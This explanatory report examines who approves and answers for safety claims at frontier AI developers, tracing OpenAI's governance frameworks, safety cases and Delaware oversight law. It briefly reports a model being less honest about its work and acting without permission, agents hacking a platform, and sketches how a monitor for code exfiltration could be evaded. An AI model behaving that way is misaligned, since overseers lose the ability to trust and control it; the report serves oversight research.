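# Accountability for misleading safety claims in AI developers' approval processes

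## Safety claims and the people who rely on them

A safety claim is a statement that an AI model, safeguard or process meets a stated safety condition. For example, a company might claim that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that a monitoring system will detect a model's attempts to leave its test environment. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), make such claims internally before they make them to anyone else. Someone in the company asserts that a risk is acceptable, and someone more senior, who usually did not run the tests, relies on that assertion and lets the work go ahead. A claim is misleading if it would give a reasonable recipient a false belief about safety, whether or not anyone meant it to. Establishing accountability for a misleading claim means identifying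 who made it, who relied on it and who has to answer for it.

### What a developer has to decide

Public release is the last of several decisions about a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages. During research, the company trains and tests a model inside sandboxes, sealed computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances a stage. During training it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, and later it relies increasingly on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Evidence that was sufficient for training may therefore not be relevant to release.

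Developers make some decisions during a stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one from August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on the models it intended to deploy for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

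A month later OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI still hoped to train further on the same base model, so dropping the release did not settle whether training could continue.

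The decision to use a system internally is the easiest to overlook, because no customer sees it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts internal use as deployment, since its definition covers applying a system to real-world tasks as well as releasing it to users. The paper argues that a developer should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

### Where the claims are written down

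The evaluation report is the document closest to the facts. In it, testers state what they tried, which version of the model they tested, and what happened. A safety case is an argument, based on such results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests, risks and safeguards for outsiders.

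The safety framework behind these is the developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, which safeguards it requires and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies had set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards fell short, but they had expressed only an intention to explore outside or board oversight.

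OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three categories of capability that the company tracks (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. A claim such as "the model is below High in cybersecurity" therefore helps determine which safeguards OpenAI must have. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI concluded on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools.

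### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and describes the argument as a rule that bridges what the writer knows or assumes and the claim at issue. An invented example shows the pieces. A developer wants its programmers to use a new model, M, on the company's own code. The worry is that M might send confidential code to an outside server. The safety team writes:

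- Claim: if M tries to send code out during internal use, the monitor will catch at least 99 attempts in 100.
- Evidence: testers staged 300 attempts, and the monitor caught all of them.
- Argument: if the monitor really missed one attempt in 100, it would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.049). A miss rate that high or higher is hard to square with the result.
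- Assumptions: the monitor runs in every session, and the staged attempts resemble the ones M would make.
- Defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail: the testers may have used a few tricks with small variations, in which case they did not run 300 independent trials. Some programmers may reach M through a tool that the monitor does not cover.

A safety claim depends mostly on the argument and its assumptions. A monitor that scores 300 out of 300 could still fail on the first unfamiliar trick, and only the argument gives a reader grounds to think otherwise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by three researchers at the University of York, faults one AI safety case template for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

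Defeaters deserve the same attention as evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists them for a safety case about a company called RobotCorp, which builds on an earlier case from Google DeepMind. The list includes two claims that rest on the same proxy test rather than on independent evaluations, and a premise about oversight that was withdrawn for lack of evidence. The paper treats an open defeater as a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as proof that the case will fail. Many of the listed defeaters would defeat a case that rested only on inability (the model could not do the harm if it tried), but they do less damage where the case also rests on control (safeguards would stop it). The case for M rests only on control, so if the monitor fails, nothing else in the document supports the claim.

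OpenAI has proposed assigning someone to look for holes in safety cases. Its September 2026 guidelines call for a different team member to write a dissent report on each safety case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and require the training team to respond, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### A borrowed method

AI developers took the safety case from older industries. British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965, Feakins and colleagues write, and engineers in aerospace, defence and car-making have long used it. In those fields it is a working document that engineers maintain from the start of design until they retire the system. The York researchers argue that AI developers have adopted the name without much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its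 development, and testing is one step among many. In the AI safety cases the researchers reviewed, developers mostly argue, at the end of development, that testers found nothing wrong. The danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that merely justifies a decision already made.

OpenAI concedes part of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. The company wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply the idea to training, where the York researchers had found it underdeveloped. But as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training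 AI models safer* points out, they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

By 18 November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Seven weeks is a short time to reach a guiding goal, so the company is more likely using the term for documents that do not yet meet it. In an AI developer's publication, "safety case" does not necessarily imply the rigour it does in a nuclear plant.

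### One claim along the chain

Suppose the claim about M now travels upward and outward from the people who tested the monitor.

The evaluator sees the most, because she can stage the attempts herself and read what M did. But she has to trust that the model and monitor she tests are the ones the programmers will use, and if she works for an outside organisation, she sees only what the developer shows her. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors who work inside the company for limited periods. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Its team gets selected models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees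 unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. OpenAI says the protocols balance deep access with security, confidentiality and independence. Three former OpenAI safety researchers object that the structure makes it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

The developer's safety team receives the evaluator's report and writes the safety case. It can rerun the trials and ask what counted as a catch. Logs help here if nobody can alter them, which is why OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express, recommend write-once storage for records of what agents did. The team cannot easily see whether engineers in another department have switched the monitor on for every session, so it has to take their word for it.

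A review committee examines the case next. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that recommends safeguards. Its members can test the logic of the case, ask what might undermine it and call for more trials. They are unlikely to repeat the 300 attempts, so they have to trust that the safety team reported every trial, including any batch that went badly before the testers adjusted the monitor.

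An executive then decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. The executive may see a one-page summary, or perhaps only a line to the effect that monitoring is adequate for internal use. He can ask who disagreed and what would change their minds, and he can refuse approval. But he depends almost entirely on people below him for the technical substance, while he knows very well what a delay would cost.

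The board is further removed. At OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The September guidelines, as 卜 reports them, would open the safety case to that committee and give auditors enough access to verify it. Directors could then send an auditor to count the sessions in which the monitor was actually running. Otherwise, they can question only the managers who come before them, and only on matters those managers choose to raise.

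A regulator starts from what the developer has filed or published. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says shows how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk process applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. M, which only employees use, may or may not be covered, depending on how the developer describes the danger. An official can compare that description with the company's stated rules, but has to trust it unless the law lets her investigate whether it is accurate.

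The public has the least information for judging safety claims. If the developer never releases M, there may be no system card. Outsiders often cannot reproduce the figures that developers do publish. Late in 2026 OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that the numbers come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.

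Inside the company, the people who make the decision know less about the evidence than the people who gathered it. An executive with the power to block approval may have read only one line about the trials, and the evaluator who watched them has no such power.

### What accountability means

Much later work rests on the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Writing about the institutions of the European Union, he complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor stands to gain or suffer as a result. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor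 or even a journalist.

For Bovens, an accountability relationship requires that the actor could face consequences, even if it never does. These can include fines, dismissal, a ruined reputation, or a veto by the forum over what the actor wants to do. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only expose a failure still counts if someone else can act on the exposure. Bovens also allows for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, such as an audit nobody required. On this reading, OpenAI's outside assessors could form part of an accountability relationship, provided the company must answer their questions and somebody can act on what they find.

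Transparency alone does not make a developer accountable. A developer that publishes a system card gives the public information, but no reader can make the company explain the 300 trials or face consequences for describing them badly. Bovens treats openness as only a prerequisite for accountability, because a forum needs information.

Blame is a verdict that someone did wrong, and people can reach it without hearing from that person. An accountability process can also end in approval, as when the safety team explains its case for M, the committee questions it about the defeaters, and the team answers well. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because a court is only one of several forums, with its own rules and penalties. A misleading claim might break no law, but its writer might still have to answer for it to the committee that relied on it. A company might also pay damages without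 any individual having to explain what she knew.

One part of OpenAI's September guidelines comes close to Bovens's definition because it names an actor and attaches a consequence. As 卜 describes the guidelines, the senior leaders in charge of a training run answer directly for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company takes this into account in their performance reviews. It is harder to guarantee that the reviewers can ask informed questions after something has gone wrong. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as well as judging and sanctioning. For M, the reviewers would need to know what the safety team told the committee about the monitor and exactly what the executive agreed to.

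## What counts as an approval

An approval is a decision, by someone with authority to refuse, that a stated action may go ahead. In the example of model M, the executive approves internal use if he could have kept M from the company's programmers and decides to let them use it. If the engineers switch M on before telling him, he hasn't approved its use, because someone else has already made the decision.

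His approval is also limited to the action he agreed to. Suppose he let 50 programmers use M with the monitor running, and a month later the company connected M to an automated system that works overnight. Nobody approved the second use, even if everyone involved remembers him approving M.

Documentation alone is not an approval. In September 2026, OpenAI was working on a framework to codify the documentation it wants before a frontier training run continues. A safety team could complete and file that documentation and carry on training without anyone having read it and agreed. The requirement would produce approvals only if the framework gave a particular person the job of reading the documentation and the power to stop the run.

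### Advice, oversight, vetoes and exemptions

A recommendation is advice about what the decision should be. The committee that reviewed M can advise against using it but cannot stop the executive from going ahead. If M then leaks confidential code, the committee is accountable for the quality of its advice. The executive is accountable for the decision even if he followed that advice, though following it gives him a better defence.

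Consultation demands less than approval, since a person who is consulted need not reach a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers the company's models pose, includes an unusual example in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the misalignment assessment. Such a review might expose a gap in the reasoning, but a company cannot fire or sue a model, so a person still has to answer for the consequences.

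Oversight means examining how other people decide, often after they have done so. Suppose the directors hear about M two weeks after the programmers start using it. If they can reverse the executive's decision, they can order the company to switch M off, though they could not have prevented a leak during those two weeks. They are accountable for what they did once they knew, and for any failure to ask sooner. Directors who can only request information could not have refused M's use at any point.

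A veto is the power to stop an action without the power to start it. Suppose the head of security can veto M but is on holiday the week the question comes up. M goes ahead because she hasn't objected. If the company had required her approval instead, M would have stayed switched off. When something goes wrong after an unused veto, she has to explain why she didn't object, unless nobody told her about M. In that case, whoever should have told her has to explain instead.

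An exemption is a decision that a model or test does not need to go through review. An engineer might exempt M as a minor update to a model the committee has already examined, in which case nobody checks whether the monitor still works. The engineer has judged only that the review rules do not apply to M, not that M is safe, and is accountable for that classification. In a launch log, an exemption can look just like an approval because the project goes ahead either way. The distinction matters in the disputes over OpenAI's releases of 2022 and 2023.

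### OpenAI's first framework and its board committee

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the same date for the framework's proposal and enactment in its entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. A company can adopt or change such rules in a day.

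Under this framework, a preparedness team led by Aleksander Madry tested models and sent a monthly report to the new Safety Advisory Group. The group analysed the team's work and sent recommendations to Altman and the board, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. Altman and his leadership team could then decide whether to release a system. ETV Bharat quotes OpenAI as saying that leadership "is the decision-maker" and the board "holds the right to reverse decisions".

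Altman and his team could refuse a release and were accountable for one that proved unsafe, but the advisory group had no power to refuse. The chief executive also appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The board could reverse decisions, and the group was to send its reports to leadership and the board at the same time, so a director who read them promptly could have objected before a launch.

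In September 2024 OpenAI strengthened the board's role in approvals. The Safety and Security Committee had spent 90 days reviewing the company's processes, and OpenAI announced that it was adopting the committee's recommendations in five areas, beginning with independent governance for safety and security. The committee could now delay launches. It had also reviewed the safety test results for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was fit for launch.

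The committee's power to delay a launch is a temporary veto. It does not make the committee the approver of o1, because a launch did not need the committee's agreement and could go ahead unless the committee stepped in. But members who have read the test results can't later claim they didn't know about them. If o1 had caused harm that could have been foreseen from the results, the committee would have had to explain why it let the launch proceed.

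OpenAI has not always described the advisory group's role precisely. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had set the group up "to provide structured oversight and decision making". A reader could reasonably conclude from this that the group approved releases. Two months later, OpenAI published a second version of the framework, which makes clear that the group does not approve releases.

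### Who decides under the April 2025 framework

The second version gives a fuller account of the process. As OpenAI sets it out, a model passes through these steps:

1. Staff establish whether the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend the frontier, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. If coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination.
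2. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper research first.
3. For a model that has reached the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It maps each route to severe harm to the safeguards against it, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.
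4. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from leadership. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

Appendix B of the framework, on decision-making, leaves little doubt that the approval happens at step 4. The group must give leadership a recommendation and its reasons, but leadership can decide without the group taking part, so the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the chair and members, and decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a recommendation could reflect the chair's judgement even if every other member objected.

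Concentrating the decision like this has advantages. When one person accepts the risk, the board knows whom to question afterwards, which is harder to work out if six committees have each endorsed part of a launch. In an emergency, nobody has to wait for an advisory body to finish its work. But the chief executive is also responsible for the business that a delay would hurt, and nobody outside his chain of command has to approve a release. His power to designate a deputy also weakens the advantage of having a single decision-maker, because outsiders may not know whom he designated for a particular model. OpenAI does not commit in the framework to publishing the name.

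Appendix B also changes how the board learns of a decision. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports, but does not repeat the 2023 commitment to send the group's reports to leadership and the board at the same time. The directors can still reverse a decision, but to do so before a launch, they may now have to know what information to request.

The advisory group makes some decisions itself before step 4. It approves threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and which OpenAI uses to set its thresholds. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group's ruling is final. Although the group cannot block a release, it can therefore exempt a model from needing a Capabilities Report by ruling that the framework does not cover it. If the group concludes that a model is below High, it can also recommend no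 further action, and leadership may then never have to consider whether the safeguards would hold.

Some exemptions require no decision from anyone. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model it has already found to be below High, or trains a smaller model to imitate it, the new version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless staff have reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If they miss such an increase, nobody will have decided to skip the safeguards, so there may be no particular person to question.

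Astra shows how a finding about capability differs from an approval. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", the first such designation it had made. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs. Work can continue only if someone judges the safeguards adequate and accepts the remaining risk. Appendix B assigns that decision to the chief executive or a designate, whereas the "we" in *Path to Astra* could also include the testers and the advisory group.

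OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Two weeks before the Astra designation, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. Appendix B determines who approved a model under the 2025 text. For a later model, an investigator would first have to establish which text was in force when the model was approved.

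### Companies in place of officers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 mainly sets out which legal entity owes which duty. Section 6 makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European Union's code of practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. The section names no individual office, but for more detail on deployment governance it refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which covers the chief executive's role.

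OpenAI can therefore change who accepts risk under the governance framework by rewriting Appendix B, without changing section 6. When it published the new document, the company called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The document is vague about approval in other places as well. A model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the text does not identify who can accept that risk and approve the model. OpenAI was more specific about amendments to the document itself. It lists five posts whose holders may propose them, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, and puts the legal department in charge of the process.

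The 2026 document, however, goes further than its predecessor on written reasons. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A record of this kind for M might list the monitor running in every session as a condition of approval. If engineers later switched the monitor off for some users, they could not claim that the original approval covered the change.

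The table compares the decision rights in OpenAI's three governance texts.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Preparedness team | Staff, not further specified | Staff, not further specified |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group, and outside experts "as available and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Altman and his leadership team | Chief executive or a designate | As in April 2025, by cross-reference |
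| Who can overrule | Board | Board | As in April 2025; the Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes |
| Written justification | Reports and "scorecards" on models | The advisory group's reasoning; for major deployments, published reasons for the decision | Reasons why the risk is acceptable, and conditions under which they may fail |
| Who answers | Leadership | Chief executive or a designate | Two companies; an individual office only by cross-reference |

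In its November 2026 account of the safety reviews between stages, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and that the board's committee oversees them. Under Appendix B, by contrast, the group is responsible for reviewing the reports on every deployment the framework covers.

The looser wording may be harmless, since the November account covers research as well as deployment, and few people would want a senior committee to examine every sandboxed experiment. An explanatory article also doesn't amend the framework. But someone who reads that a model passed its safety review cannot infer from the article that the advisory group saw the model. They would need to know who carried out the review and whether that person could have stopped the model.

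### How other developers compare

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each of 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored governance first and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. A company earned less for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will.

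Anthropic scored highest on governance, at 49%. OpenAI received 35%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, against a median of 20% for all 12 companies. A company that combined the best provision found anywhere on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. That was the highest combined score of the four groups of criteria, and the furthest above the median. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need developing. If so, technical immaturity is a poor explanation for the low governance scores, because a company can write down who makes decisions without new scientific methods.

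The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They singled out Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework for relying on such language, quoting the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". If a policy doesn't identify who decides what is necessary, readers can't tell from it who would be accountable for a bad decision.

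The criterion closest to a named office is whether a company has a dedicated executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 75%, for a post it calls the Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median was 0%, and the researchers did not credit OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI with such a post. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

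A dedicated risk officer can help to establish who answers for a decision, but the officer is an approver only if they can refuse. An officer can refuse if no model ships without their signature, but not if they only write a memo that the chief executive is free to ignore.

The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so the company's leading score applies to a policy it has since replaced. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes to how the company governs and reviews these reports. It also has a section on the review that takes place before internal deployment.

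Critics argue that version 3 weakened the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists complaints from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin says the new version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate Frontier Compliance Framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing, among other things, the company's extensive published reports and its decision to delay its Mythos model.

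Both men could be right, because people can have the power to refuse without having a duty to use it. The delay to Mythos suggests that people at Anthropic can hold a model back when they choose to. Calvin complains that the policy no longer obliges them to. If he has read it correctly, an executive who approved a model on weak evidence would have shown poor judgement without breaking a company rule, and would be harder to hold to account.

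Readers can't use the governance scores to rank developers by how clearly they assign approval, because the scores combine decision-making with advice, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. A company could name its approver precisely and still score badly because it has no internal auditor. The researchers derived their criteria from a paper led by one of their own co-authors, Siméon Campos. They disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came second on governance with 38%. They published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

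Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down. A company with careful approval practices and a thin document would score lower than one with a detailed document that its managers ignore. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could notice that lapse because the model card should have been public, but they would see no sign if an executive skipped an internal approval.

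## Decision records, and how a committee can avoid making a decision

A framework sets out who should approve a model. To find out who actually approved it, an investigator needs a decision record, which is a dated document stating what the company decided, who decided it, on what evidence, under what conditions and over what dissent. Many committees keep only minutes, which can be far less informative. Everyone who was in the room would understand an entry such as "M discussed, monitoring adequate, approved". A year later, an investigator couldn't tell from it which use of M the committee had in mind, or whether anyone had mentioned the trials that went badly.

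A fuller record for M, the invented model from the earlier sections, might have eight entries.

| Entry | Record for M | What an outsider can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May 50 programmers use M on the company's code, with the monitor running? | Whether the approval also covered the automated overnight system |
| Model version | The copy of M saved on 3 March, with version 2 of the monitor | Whether the programmers got the system that the testers tried |
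| Evidence seen | A two-page summary, the results of the 300 trials, and an earlier batch in which the monitor missed four attempts | Whether the executive knew about the earlier misses |
| Decision | Approved | Whether anyone agreed, or merely failed to object |
| Conditions | The monitor runs in every session; the head of engineering confirms this by 1 April | Whether the approval still held on the day of a leak |
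| Dissent | One committee member thought the staged attempts were too alike | Whether anyone had foreseen the problem |
| Date | 12 March | What the executive could have known at the time |
| Signatory | The executive, who could have refused | Who has to explain the decision |

The evidence entry is the easiest to get wrong. If the safety team lists everything it had on file, the executive will look better informed than he was. The record should show what he read, even if that was only the summary. The date is important because someone who writes the record after a leak already knows which risk turned out to matter.

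No frontier AI developer is known to publish the minutes of the committees that review its models. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, lawsuits and documents that companies write for publication, so they can't check how good a developer's private records are.

### Going ahead without a decision

An action can go ahead in at least seven ways without a recorded decision to allow it. Two of them have been reported at an AI developer, in both cases OpenAI.

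One way to avoid a decision is to exempt a model from review. If an engineer does this, the file may show why he skipped the review, but not whether the model was safe enough to use. GPT-4 Turbo's reported exemption from review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board is an example, though the exemption is disputed.

A committee can also avoid a decision when nobody counts a test as a deployment. Engineers might give M to the programmers "to see how it does" and argue that they are still gathering evidence, so the rules on deployment don't yet apply. But the programmers are using M on real code, and if that code leaks, nobody can establish who accepted the risk. A test of GPT-4 in India raised this problem when it reportedly went ahead without the safety board's approval.

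For most of the rest, the documented examples come from other industries, including several from Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people, and a shareholder sued its directors. Strine (2019) set out the shareholder's allegations, which had not yet been tested at trial, in the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

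A company may treat a recommendation as an approval. The committee advises that a model is ready, the executive assumes that the committee has decided, and the committee assumes that the executive will decide. Afterwards nobody can say who had the authority to refuse. No AI developer is publicly known to have released a model this way, though OpenAI's loose description of its advisory group in February 2025 could encourage the mistake. Blue Bell's directors similarly pointed in court to outside audits and government inspections. Strine answered that these did not show that the board itself was monitoring food safety.

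Conditional approvals fail when nobody checks the conditions. If the head of engineering never confirms that the monitor runs in every session, the programmers have M and the file contains an approval, but an investigator can't tell whether that approval ever took effect. Regulators' demands on Blue Bell went wrong in the same way, though they weren't conditions on an internal approval. At the company's Texas plant in July 2009, federal inspectors saw condensation dripping into cartons, and the chief executive assured them that the company took condensation seriously. Ten months later they found another drip. Alabama's inspectors required changes at the company's plant there in 2012, ordered cleaning and repairs again in 2013, and made similar observations in 2014.

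Silence can also pass for consent, as when a manager tells the directors that M will go live on Friday unless someone objects, and no one replies. The directors may have agreed, or they may never have opened the message. OpenAI's board committee, which can delay a launch but doesn't have to approve one, could leave the same uncertainty if nobody recorded what its members had read. Two days after Blue Bell's first recall, its board heard that more information would follow. According to Strine, the board then left the response to management instead of holding more frequent emergency meetings.

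An oral decision may be made properly, but nobody can later establish its terms. The executive who says yes to M in a corridor may be thinking of 50 programmers, while the engineer who asked him is thinking of the whole company. Both could later give honest accounts of the conversation. Blue Bell's minutes for April 2014 note only that the directors "discussed briefly" the operations of two plants, although laboratory tests had found listeria at one of them that month.

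Finally, a company can conduct its deliberations under legal privilege, the rule that lets a client withhold confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice. If the general counsel chairs the discussion of M, the company may claim privilege over it. A court could generally still obtain the test results, since privilege protects communications and not the underlying facts, but the executive's reasons for accepting the risk might stay hidden. There is no well-known example of an AI developer's reasons for a safety approval being concealed this way, but successful concealment would be hard to detect from outside.

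### Missing records in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are organised under Delaware law, which requires directors to oversee the company's main risks. A shareholder who accuses directors of neglecting this duty brings a Caremark claim, named after a 1996 ruling. These claims are notoriously difficult to win. The shareholder must show bad faith, and it is enough that the directors made no effort to set up a system for learning about risks, or set one up and consciously ignored it.

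The lower court ruled against the Blue Bell shareholder because it read his complaint as saying that the company's controls had worked badly, not that it had none. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019, largely because he had found so little about sanitation in the board's minutes. Managers received ten positive tests for listeria during 2014, but that year's minutes mentioned sanitation only once, when a manager said in September that a recent audit "went well".

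Strine inferred from such gaps that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors had received some good news but not the reports that gave a very different picture. They replied that managers had regularly briefed them on "operational issues". This did not persuade Strine, because managers probably touch on operations at every board meeting of every company. He wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a business that made only ice cream.

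The court relied on the empty minutes only to let the shareholder's case proceed, and did not find that the directors had broken their duty. At that stage, it had to draw every fair inference in his favour. The result was still important because many Caremark claims fail once the shareholder has to concede that the board had some system for monitoring the risk.

In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to dismiss a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors over aircraft safety. The absence of board-level safety discussion from the records counted against the directors in that case too. In *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the law firm advised boards to monitor "mission critical" safety risks and to document that work in a form they could produce to shareholders. In *Hughes v. Hu*, according to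 the law firm Duane Morris, the court drew inferences against the defendants from both what the minutes contained and what they omitted.

A court might well consider model safety mission critical for a company that sells little except AI models. But the Delaware test is about whether directors tried to keep themselves informed. A board that heard a safety report every quarter would be much better placed than Blue Bell's, even if its minutes never identified the person who approved a particular model. These cases therefore give companies more reason to record that the board discussed safety than to keep a record like the one for M.

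### Which records a shareholder can see

The Blue Bell shareholder obtained the minutes through Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) narrowed that right for demands made after 17 February 2025, including demands about earlier events.

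In the current Delaware Code, Section 220 defines books and records as nine kinds of document. They include minutes of the board and its committees, records of any action those bodies took, and materials they received in connection with those actions. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the documents "with reasonable particularity", and the documents must relate specifically to that purpose. In a suit to enforce the right to inspect, a court generally can't order the company to produce anything else.

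There are two exceptions. If a company has no board minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, though only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. The second exception covers "other specific records", if the shareholder shows a compelling need for them and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls the second exception potentially more significant and notes that it was absent from the original bill.

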